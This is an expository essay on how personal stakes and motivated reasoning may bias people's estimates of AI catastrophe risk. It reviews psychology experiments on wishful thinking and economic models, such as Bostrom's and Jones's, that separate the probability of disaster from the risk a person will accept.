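# Personal stakes and biased judgment of AI risk in technology communities

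## What personal stakes are and how they can bend a risk estimate

A personal stake in artificial intelligence is anything a person could gain or lose, in money, lifespan, standing or meaning, from how AI turns out or from what other people believe about it. Many people who publish estimates of the danger from advanced AI have such a stake. For example, an engineer who puts the danger at 2% may own shares in the company building the system, and a campaigner who puts it at 80% may have given up a career to warn about it. These stakes don't make either estimate wrong, but people need some idea of how stakes affect judgment when they decide how far to rely on an estimate or make their own.

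A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated bad outcome by a stated date. In most of these disputes the outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In public, people often give these estimates, informally called "p(doom)", without a date and sometimes without specifying the outcome, which makes them hard to compare. A person's acceptable risk, the highest probability of disaster at which they would still go ahead, is a separate quantity that depends on values as well as facts.

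### Who has a stake

Staff at AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, earn salaries and often hold equity whose value depends on the company's success. Many also hope that their work will cure diseases, and some fear that a less careful rival will develop the technology first. Investors want a return and fear rules that would shrink the market.

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. They expect it to bring abundance, and they fear stagnation or state control more than they fear AI itself. Transhumanists hope that technology will lift the biological limits on human life, above all ageing. Some of them see advanced AI as their best chance of living for centuries, and they fear dying shortly before the cure arrives.

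AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced systems under human control. They hope to prevent a catastrophe, but their jobs and grants also depend on other people believing one is possible. Campaigners press governments for a pause or strict rules, often because they expect that they and everyone they know will otherwise die. These groups overlap a good deal. For example, a safety researcher may work at a laboratory, own its shares and hope to live until 2200.

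### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, usually without awareness, towards a conclusion the reasoner wants for some reason other than its truth. Its simplest form is desirability bias, which is judging an outcome more probable because one wants it. Most later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda counted any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a motive, and she distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

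In Kunda's account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their desire for that conclusion steers their search through memory for facts and rules that might support it. For example, someone who wants to expect academic success may recall past successes more readily than failures and work up a theory of why their personality suits study, without noticing that they also know enough to argue the opposite. To that person, this feels like weighing evidence, which Kunda described with a borrowed phrase, the "illusion of objectivity".

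A personal stake can bend someone's judgment only as far as they can justify the result. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, cites a study of caffeine drinkers whose knowledge of research methods limited how freely they could dismiss findings about the hazards of caffeine. A stake therefore has more influence when the evidence is open to interpretation. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, find motivated reasoning especially common where information is ambiguous. AI catastrophe is close to the extreme case because there are no past instances to count. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), an essay from the online forum LessWrong, adds that forecasters get almost none of the quick, clear feedback that trains the intuitions of a chess player or a firefighter.

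Wanting to be accurate reduces bias only in some cases. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to defend their judgments to others thought harder and showed less of several biases, but only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. Other biases persisted despite every appeal to be careful, and in one study the extra effort made people's judgments worse because they gave weight to irrelevant information.

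The words "usually without awareness" also need qualifying, because the psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people are largely aware of their own bias when the reason for it is moral. They endorse a morally desirable belief and feel justified in it, even while thinking that they lack the evidence. This could apply to a campaigner who feels a duty to err towards alarm, or to an engineer who regards hope as a duty.

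### Where a wish gets in

A risk estimate depends on many small choices, starting with which question to ask. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* compares two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed three things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe: the state of the world, the technical problem of controlling AI, and the conduct of the organisations involved. He put the chance of disaster above 90%. Part of the gap is definitional, because Soares assumed such AI would be built, while Carlsmith included the probability of that in his estimate.

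The choice of list also affects the estimate. If someone with lukewarm opinions gives each of six steps to disaster a probability of 60%, the chance of disaster comes out at about 5%. If the same person gives each of three conditions for survival a probability of 45%, the chance of survival is about 9%, and the chance of disaster is about 91%. (These inputs are invented; neither man used them.) A person who wants a low or high number can therefore get it by choosing one list over the other, without fudging any step. Nothing shows that Carlsmith or Soares chose on those grounds, and the essay cites no experiment that comes close to measuring how much such a choice affects expert opinion.

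People generally prefer to read evidence that agrees with them, and Hutmacher and colleagues cite evidence that clinical psychologists do the same when making diagnoses. The pattern is uneven, though, and it is weak for what people remember. It can even reverse, because people also study the other side in order to answer it. An accelerationist who reads every safety paper to mock it, for example, reads both sides but doesn't judge them evenly.

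The clearest evidence comes from studies of how closely people examine unwelcome news. Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran the best-known experiments in 1992. In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Decision Science News reprints the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of two of them. In one, people put saliva on a strip of paper to test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some people that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that green meant they were healthy stared at it much longer before accepting the result.

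Rechecking bad medical news can be sensible, since a mistake there has worse consequences. MacCoun reports that students with an unwelcome test result were more than twice as likely to repeat the test, as a careful person might. But they also rated the disease as less serious and more common than the healthy students did, and caution does not explain that.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, describe the double standard as two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. To test the idea, they gave 44 students a logic puzzle that most people fail. Each of four cards represented a man in a study, with his emotional type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The students had to pick the two cards that could disprove the rule that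 every man of a certain type had died early. The correct cards were the one showing that type and the one marked "late death", which people usually miss. When the rule linked another type to early death, 10% of the students chose correctly, compared with 46% when it linked their own type to early death.

People can reason better when a claim is unwelcome. MacCoun describes an experiment by Mahoney in which expert reviewers read versions of one manuscript with different results. Reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to catch an unintended error in the text. A laboratory's objections to an argument for doom may therefore be sound, and so may a campaigner's objections to the laboratory's safety tests. Their judgment is distorted by what they leave unexamined on their own side. This distortion also affects how people interpret accidents. In studies by Plous, which MacCoun also reviews,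 supporters of nuclear power felt safer after reading about a breakdown that stopped short of catastrophe, and opponents felt less safe.

Finally, a personal stake can affect when people decide they have seen enough evidence. In the other experiment that Gilbert describes, Ditto and Lopez gave people damning information about a student, one card at a time, and let them stop once they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning them over. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) names these two habits and gives the example of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked, and tobacco firms paid him as a consultant. Yudkowsky's own stake is also worth keeping in mind, since he is among the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe.

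Yudkowsky suggests that a sign of motivated stopping is settling on a comfortable answer without checking evidence that is quick and easy to get. He says a sign of motivated continuation is calling for more evidence when the existing evidence leans against the answer a person wants, and the new evidence would be expensive and take years to gather. Both sides of the AI argument can engage in motivated continuation. For example, one may ask for proof of danger before accepting any rule, and the other for proof of safety before accepting any release.

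### Four explanations of one number

Suppose an investor in AI companies says the chance of existential catastrophe by 2050 is 1%. Owning the shares may have led her, over some years, to find the worries unconvincing. Or she may have already found them unconvincing and bought the shares for that reason. She may have reached 1% by weighing the arguments in a way that didn't depend on her shares. Or she may privately think the chance is 10% but say 1% to avoid alarming her clients. The same four explanations could apply to a campaigner who says 60%.

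People sometimes choose a stake because of what they already believe, and the link between stake and belief is then a selection effect. In that case the individual has not bent her judgment to suit her holdings, but what the public hears is still distorted. Companies that build AI mostly attract people who already thought it worth building, and campaigns about AI risk attract people who were already frightened, so counting opinions within either group reveals little about the world outside it.

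Sincerity is weaker evidence of unbiased judgment than people tend to suppose, because the person Kunda describes is sincere. Other people say things for effect, and outsiders are bad at telling the two apart. MacCoun had assumed that scientists funded by the tobacco industry had sold their objectivity, but surveys surprised him by showing that most of them acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. The money had not bought most of these scientists' private beliefs on those two points. MacCoun uses the term "advocacy" for the selective use of evidence to promote a hypothesis, and he thinks it is defensible where everybody knows it is happening, as in a courtroom. It becomes a problem when an audience mistakes an advocate for an impartial judge.

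It is even harder to tell a wish from a prior belief, because people very often want something to be true that they already had reason to believe. A laboratory engineer who dismisses a warning may be protecting the value of her shares, or she may be reasoning correctly from years of watching systems behave. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* cites a formal proof by Little (2025) that if an observer knows only a proxy for a person's motive, such as party membership, and does not know the person's earlier beliefs, then some unbiased reasoner with different starting beliefs would show exactly the same observable beliefs. An employer's name is the same kind of proxy. Experiments can do better by measuring beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one by Celniker and Ditto (2024) that did this and also hid a study's results from some of the people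 rating its methods. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias.

All this is a reason to be slow to accuse people of bias. Bias is easier to allege than to establish, as MacCoun points out, and the accuser has a point of view too. Partisans on opposite sides of a dispute will watch the same news report and each see it as favouring the other side.

### Which way each stake pulls

Two kinds of stake have technical names. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group that shares a belief. Millenarian belief is the belief that a sudden, total and imminent change will save or destroy the world. Either version can give a person's life a great deal of meaning. The table shows how each stake could affect a risk estimate. These effects are possibilities to check, and some may turn out to be weak or absent.

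| Stake | How it could lower a risk estimate | How it could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Alarm may bring rules that cut the value of shares | Alarm may bring grants and donations, or advertise a product's power |
| Lifespan | Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing wants to hear that going ahead is safe | Someone who expects a very long life has more to lose and dwells on threats |
| Career and standing | Nobody likes to think that ten years' work was dangerous | Someone who has predicted disaster in public looks foolish if the danger fades |
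| Group | Colleagues treat worry as naive | Friends treat confidence as shallow or complicit |
| Meaning | AI is the rescue, and building it is the great task | AI is the doom, and stopping it is the great task |

Each stake in the table can bias a risk estimate in either direction. A company may play down the dangers of what it sells, as people commonly assume, but it can also gain from calling its own system dangerous. The warning implies to customers and investors that the system is powerful. It may also attract recruits who care about safety, and invite regulation that a rich firm can afford and a small competitor cannot. The same company may reassure one audience and warn another in the same week. You therefore can't tell from a person's employer whether they are biased toward overstating or understating the risk. Pessimists have mixed motives too, since someone who has staked their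 reputation on predicting catastrophe has an interest in being right, but a much larger interest in being wrong because the catastrophe would harm them as well.

Anyone judging a risk estimate from a person with a stake can first separate that person's values from their beliefs. "The risk is worth taking" may rest on a low probability or on a high acceptable risk, and evidence about AI bears directly only on the probability. The next step is to estimate how much each stake is likely to shift the probability. This shift is convenient to measure in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 0.25. A stake that doubles the odds raises an estimate of 20% to 33%, but raises 1% to only about 2%.

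The next step is to check whether published estimates vary with the forecasters' stakes, since an effect that seems obvious in theory may not appear in the data. Two useful sources of comparison are superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree run a joint study and settle in advance what evidence would count. Any adjustment to an estimate should come after this check and be no larger than the evidence on that particular stake supports. Some people with stakes, such as regulators or members of a company's safety board, also have a duty to judge or decide impartially. They have a conflict of interest, and a private correction is not enough. Their institutions need rules about who may decide, written before anyone knows which way the decision will go.

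## Separating the probability of disaster from the risk a person will accept

When someone says that building advanced AI is "worth the risk", it helps to ask separately how likely they think disaster is and how high a chance of it they would accept, because a hope can be a good reason to change only the second answer. For example, a 75-year-old woman who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a sound reason to accept a higher chance of disaster than her granddaughter would. But her hope shouldn't lower her estimate of that chance, because her wish to live longer doesn't affect whether people can control an AI system.

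In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) worked out how much such a hope can raise the risk a person will accept. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom has stakes on both sides of the question. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made him one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

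### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He gives the average living person 40 more years without it, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, a launch gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as

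x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years means m₀ is 2.5%. The cutoff rises to 98.6% if life after success is twice as good as life now, and falls to 33% if quality stays the same and medicine adds only 20 years.

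The x in these formulas is the chance that everyone dies immediately. Existential catastrophe is broader, because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. A person's own "p(doom)" is therefore comparable with the 97% only if both numbers refer to the same outcome.

The formulas give the cutoffs below for people with different amounts of life ahead of them. The last column, explained later, applies when people can wait for AI to become safer.

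| Years left without superintelligence | Now or never, 1,400 years after success | Now or never, 20 extra years after success | Free to wait, 1,400 years after success, risk falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.4% | 69% | 51% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% | 19% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% | 13% |
| 200 | 85.7% | 9% | 4% |

Suppose two people both put the risk of disaster at 40% and expect success to add 20 years to their lives. The one with 9 years left can expect 17.4 years if the AI is launched (60% of 29), so she should favor a launch. The one with 60 years left can expect 48 years (60% of 80), so he should oppose it. They disagree about what to do even though they agree about AI, and neither has made a mistake. If success adds 1,400 years instead, both should favor a launch, because the gain is so large that their ages hardly matter.

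The benefit of a successful launch is also a forecast, and wishful thinking can distort it as easily as it can distort a risk estimate. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch is certain to bring the 1,400 years. If there is only a 10% chance that it does, and people otherwise live as long as they would have anyway, the cutoff for the average person falls from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, it falls to 25%. A person with even a slim hope of a cure for ageing can therefore justify accepting a high risk of disaster, so anyone assessing that person's acceptable risk should ask what the hope is based on.

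### When people can wait

The 97% has attracted most attention, but Bostrom spends most of the paper on a more realistic choice, in which people can delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of a failed launch, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. In his basic version the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. His formula for the best launch date can be rearranged to show how low the risk should be before a person launches:

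(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress (a 10% fall each year makes r about 0.105). For the average person this comes to 19%. The option of waiting has cut the acceptable risk of launching now from 97% to 19%, although the person's hopes and the danger are the same as before. If the risk starts at 50%, someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, the average person 9.4 years, and someone with 9 years left should not wait at all.

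The best delay also depends heavily on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the average person should wait 3.9 years. If it starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because more people would die during the wait than the added safety would save. Two people with the same risk estimate may therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different rates of progress, which is another factual question.

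Bostrom then drops the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the now-or-never cutoff for the average person falls from 97% to 44%, and the best delay in the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the cutoff rises to 72% and the delay shrinks to 6.7 years. But with the same discounting and progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching while the risk was above 34%, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future.

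People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He adjusts for this with a figure from health economics, which lengthens the delay in the same example to 8.4 years, with a risk at launch of about 21%. The adjustment is modest, since before any discounting, a person with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death if the bet otherwise doubled their remaining life. Someone who finds that bet absurd would accept less risk than Bostrom calculates.

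In the most detailed versions of the analysis, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and slows after a year or so. Across eight scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause at that point lasts between about four months and four years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban, and states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

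### Objections to the calculation

The most common objection is that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the later generations who would never be born if superintelligence killed everyone. In a footnote, he says that the probability of doom can equally stand for the share of living people who die. A 50% chance of extinction then counts the same as the certain death of half of humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because the surviving half could still have descendants, would accept a lower risk than these formulas give.

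In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a faint chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out by itself, much as he worked out in earlier papers what follows from counting all future people. He also argued that governments in practice act more like guardians of their present citizens than of everyone who might ever live.

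In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation assumes preferences most people don't have. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question crazy and would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey to support this guess. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued the other way, citing a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about extinction in the plainest terms did not rate it as uniquely bad. Neither point establishes what risk most people would accept. Bostrom discusses love of family but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents would delay superintelligence for the sake of the young and the young would hurry it for the sake of the old.

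Haggstrom's other main objection concerns consent. The people with 9 and 60 years left can reach different answers, but a launch would affect both. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom never raises the matter. Answering a similar complaint online, Bostrom said that a patient normally has the final word on surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. That defends the calculation but leaves open who may act on the result, because being willing to accept a risk for oneself gives no authority to accept it for others.

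Haggstrom has a stake too, and he is open about it. He is 58, writes that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65, and has warned about such risks in print for at least a decade. But his objections about consent and future people do not depend on his risk estimate, so someone who put the risk at 2% could accept both.

Another objection is that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would matter a great deal. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years. In the bottom row of the table, a person who expects to live another 200 years anyway should wait until the risk is below 4%. Transhumanists therefore have reason to be more careful about AI than most people if they trust ordinary medicine to deliver long life, and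 less careful if they see AI as the only route.

Bostrom calculates what would follow from such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely one is, even though his conclusions depend on that likelihood. When commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, he accepted that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought there was a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but said that hardly anyone signs up and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly.

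Bostrom counts a failed launch as death and nothing worse. One commenter argued that AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. A person who fears that outcome more than death should accept less risk than the table shows.

### When the prize is wealth

In the simplest version of his model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. The average American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. People should use the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than this multiple. Here the ratio is 10, so they should start. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

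How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If it loses value slowly, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, as many economists prefer to assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and they should never start.

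Jones also works out the highest one-off risk that people should accept for different prizes:

| Prize if AI succeeds | Extra money loses value slowly | Faster | Faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the two right-hand columns, unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Halving the death rate, which in this version doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises it to more than 25%. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", years of life, so the gain does not shrink in value as extra money does. The hope of a longer life is therefore a much stronger stake than the hope of general prosperity. Accepting a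 25% risk can be reasonable for somebody who expects AI to double human lifespans, but somebody who accepts it for growth alone probably has unusual preferences or has not thought the number through.

In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth, to under 1% in one case, but raises it above 90% when AI also halves the death rate, because future generations would enjoy the longer lives too. Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer, which made a big difference to Bostrom's results. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people feel otherwise.

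### Whether the hope also moves the forecast

In all these formulas, the probability of disaster is an input that does not depend on a person's age or hopes. Bostrom keeps this probability separate from the risk a person will accept. As Haggstrom notes, he has not withdrawn his earlier view that AI could well cause human extinction, but argues that the potential benefits may justify the risk. Other people may be less careful, since someone who badly wants to live to see a cure for ageing has a motive to believe that AI will arrive soon and be safe.

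The best-known claim of this kind is the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict that a technology they long for will arrive just before the end of their own lives, a date that is plausibly distant but still soon enough to save them. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes looked at people who had predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers. She found that their predicted dates closely matched the years in which they would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar, and Kevin Kelly (2007) named the pattern after them in *The Maes-Garreau Point*.

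Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. If the law were true, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before each predictor's expected death, but they did not. Predictors most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever their age. Since most adults can expect to be alive in 20 years, the law could look true even without wishful thinking. Maes's small group may still have been guided by hope, because uploading promises immortality more directly than human-level AI does. But the larger set of predictions gives no reason to adjust someone's predicted date merely because it falls within their lifetime.

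A survey of machine-learning researchers supports the same conclusion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) found that a researcher's seniority did not predict when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. But seniority is only a rough guide to age, and an older researcher does not necessarily want to live to 200. Both studies also concern dates, and a hope could make someone too optimistic about safety without changing their timeline.

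Fear of death might also affect judgment by strengthening beliefs people already hold. According to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, people reminded of death cling more tightly to beliefs that give their lives meaning. In one of their experiments, from 1994, American students who had just written about their own deaths preferred the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of a critical one more strongly than other students did. If the theory is right, thinking about death could make accelerationists more confident that AI will rescue them, and make campaigners more confident that it will lead to disaster.

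*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated that experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory dispute the study's criteria for including participants. Until a large study reliably shows the effect, the theory is too weak a basis for adjusting anyone's risk estimate.

None of these studies asked people how much they hoped for a longer life and compared that with their estimates of the danger. A direct test would measure that hope, the risk people estimate and the risk they would accept, all in the same people, and ask what they believed before they had the hope. The results above do not rule out an effect on risk estimates, but they do not support treating someone as biased just because they want to live for centuries.

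### Signs that someone has mixed the two numbers

One sign that a person is confusing the probability of disaster with the risk they will accept is that their estimate of the probability changes after news that bears only on the benefits. Suppose an investor puts the risk at 10%, reads that AI has helped to find a promising drug against ageing, and now says 5%. The drug is a reason to accept more risk, or less if it would work without superintelligence. It is a reason to lower the estimate only if it also reveals something about how controllable AI is. A new father makes the same mistake in reverse if he raises his estimate from 10% to 20% because he now has a daughter to lose.

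Another sign that someone is confusing the probability of disaster with the risk they will accept is that they treat a reason for accepting or rejecting the risk as evidence of its size. One person might say, "A hundred and seventy thousand people die every day, so the talk of doom is overblown." Another might say, "This could kill every child on Earth, so the chance can't be only 1%." Each may have a good case for what to do, but neither has given any evidence about the probability.

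People may also change the risk they will accept to protect a decision they have already made. An engineer may say she would stop work if the risk reached 10%, then come to believe it is 15% and say that anything under 25% is tolerable given what AI could cure. People can change their values for good reasons, but if her limit rises every time her estimate does, she probably decided to continue before she chose each new limit. Similarly, a campaigner may say he would accept AI if the risk fell below 5%, then ask for 0.1% once he is convinced that it has.

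Some people will accept so much risk, or so little, that their estimate of the probability of disaster doesn't affect what they want. Someone who would launch an AI system at any risk below 90% has no practical reason to argue about whether the risk is 5% or 20%, and neither does someone who would refuse at 0.1%. If either of them argues hard over the estimate anyway, they may be trying to persuade listeners whose limits lie in between, and those listeners should give the estimate less weight.

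A person's estimate of the risk can reasonably depend in part on other people's hopes. A catastrophe by 2050 is more likely if the people in charge are impatient and likely to launch early, so a forecaster should take this into account. To avoid confusion, it helps to ask for the risk of launching a particular system on a particular date, and then to ask again with the benefits removed: "If success would not add a single day to anyone's life, how likely would disaster be?" The person may well change their mind about whether to launch, but their probability of disaster should stay the same.

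## Estimating how far wishes and fears move a probability

People usually expect what they hope for. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their candidate to win. But those figures don't show that hope changed anyone's forecast, because a candidate's strengths can lead voters both to like him and to expect him to win, and some voters come to prefer whoever looks likely to win. To measure the effect of a wish, researchers have to change what people want without changing what they know.

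### Games, matches and stated probabilities

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, searched for every experiment that had done this and found only 17 reports, most of them about games of chance. In the usual design, people know what share of the cards in a deck is marked. Drawing a marked card wins them points or money with one deck and loses them points or money with another. Before each draw, they predict whether the card will be marked.

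Across 12 samples with 841 people, the odds of predicting a marked card were 2.26 times as high when the card would win as when it would lose. The effect tended to be largest when half the cards were marked, since both answers are then equally defensible and people can choose the one they want. When researchers asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, the effect disappeared, with a ratio of 1.01. So someone who says "AI will be fine" may be expressing more hope than someone who has to give a number.

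Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people asked for a probability copied it from the known share of marked cards. Nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe, so experiments on events without known odds are a better guide. In two of these, the experimenter randomly split people into darts teams and asked how likely each side's player was to land closer to the bull's-eye. The two teams' answers differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, each favouring its own player. In another, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy quiz topics, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music. The average effect across five experiments was small (0.20 standard deviations). That average leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect, because their reports lacked the necessary detail, so the true average may be lower.

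Experience may not reduce wishful thinking. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) reports that football fans' predictions were as optimistic four months into a season as they were after four weeks. Wishful thinking can also spread. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) describes laboratory markets in which some traders bet heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took those bets as a sign of good information and became more optimistic. An observer who treats heavy investment in AI as evidence that insiders think it safe could make the same mistake.

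### Prizes and threats

In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Mayraz asked 145 Oxford students to forecast wheat prices from charts. Half were "farmers", who earned more if the price ended high, and half were "bakers", who earned more if it ended low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, the farmers' forecasts were £452 higher than the bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000.

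*Farmers and Bakers* (Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, 2022) reports the opposite result from a modified version run online with 181 people, in which the bakers' forecasts were $427 higher. Hedging might explain this. A farmer who forecasts a low price will collect the accuracy bonus if the price does fall, which softens the loss. But Mayraz's students had the same incentive to hedge, so the two results still conflict. Huseynov and colleagues also asked cattle producers to predict the prices of bulls. The producers were too optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they were given breeding data on each animal.

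Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, noticed that most laboratory studies had offered prizes, and tested threats instead. They attached 60 people in Amsterdam to a device that gives mild electric shocks and briefly showed them striped patterns that tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a shock, and in others a right tilt did. People earned money for naming the tilt correctly, and their answers had no effect on the shocks. They were right 68.6% of the time when the tilt carried a risk of shock, compared with 72.3% when it didn't.

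Three online experiments used losses of money instead of shocks. Across these and the shock experiment, 1,114 people identified safe patterns correctly 78.1% of the time and threatening ones 69.8% of the time. In a fifth experiment, half of 600 people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Those facing losses were 14 percentage points more accurate when the pattern was harmless than when it meant a loss. Those facing gains leaned about 5 points towards the answer they did not want.

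If this carries over to AI, dread of a catastrophe would lead people to underestimate its probability, and hope of wealth or a longer life would have a weaker effect. A campaigner who lies awake worrying about AI would have at least as much motive to believe the danger isn't real as an engineer who rarely thinks about it. Whether something counts as a loss or a gain depends on what people regard as already theirs, so an investor may see a fall in the value of her shares as a loss even if she has never sold any.

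### Comfort against the cost of error

Many economists explain wishful thinking as a trade-off between the comfort a belief brings now and the worse decisions it leads to if it is false. In lecture slides, the economist Leahy (2017) says that any such theory needs a reason for people to care about their beliefs beyond accuracy and a limit on which beliefs they can choose.

Engelmann and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p of a bad outcome, and a person settles on a belief b. Her anxiety costs her A × b, where A is larger if the outcome is worse or if she is more anxious by nature. Her error costs her (M/2 + λ)(p − b)². Here M is what she has riding on accuracy, and λ is the mental cost of believing something that the evidence contradicts, which is higher when the evidence is clear. She chooses the b that makes her total cost as small as possible:

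A × b + (M/2 + λ)(p − b)²

Lowering b slightly saves anxiety at the rate A and adds to the cost of error at the rate (M + 2λ)(p − b). She stops when the two rates are equal, which gives

p − b = A / (M + 2λ)

With A = 0.1, M = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, her belief is 5 percentage points lower than the evidence supports. If the evidence is more ambiguous and λ falls to 0.25, the gap doubles to 10 points. If being wrong would also do her no harm, so that M is 0, the gap doubles again to 20 points.

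Long-range AI forecasts seem to meet both conditions for a large bias. Mayraz suggests that lasting disagreement among informed experts is a sign that wishes can influence judgment, and informed people have put the risk from AI anywhere from about 5% to more than 90%. Most forecasters also lose little by being wrong, because one person's estimate rarely changes what happens and nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people limit the influence of their wishes when they expect someone to check their predictions, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to check it.

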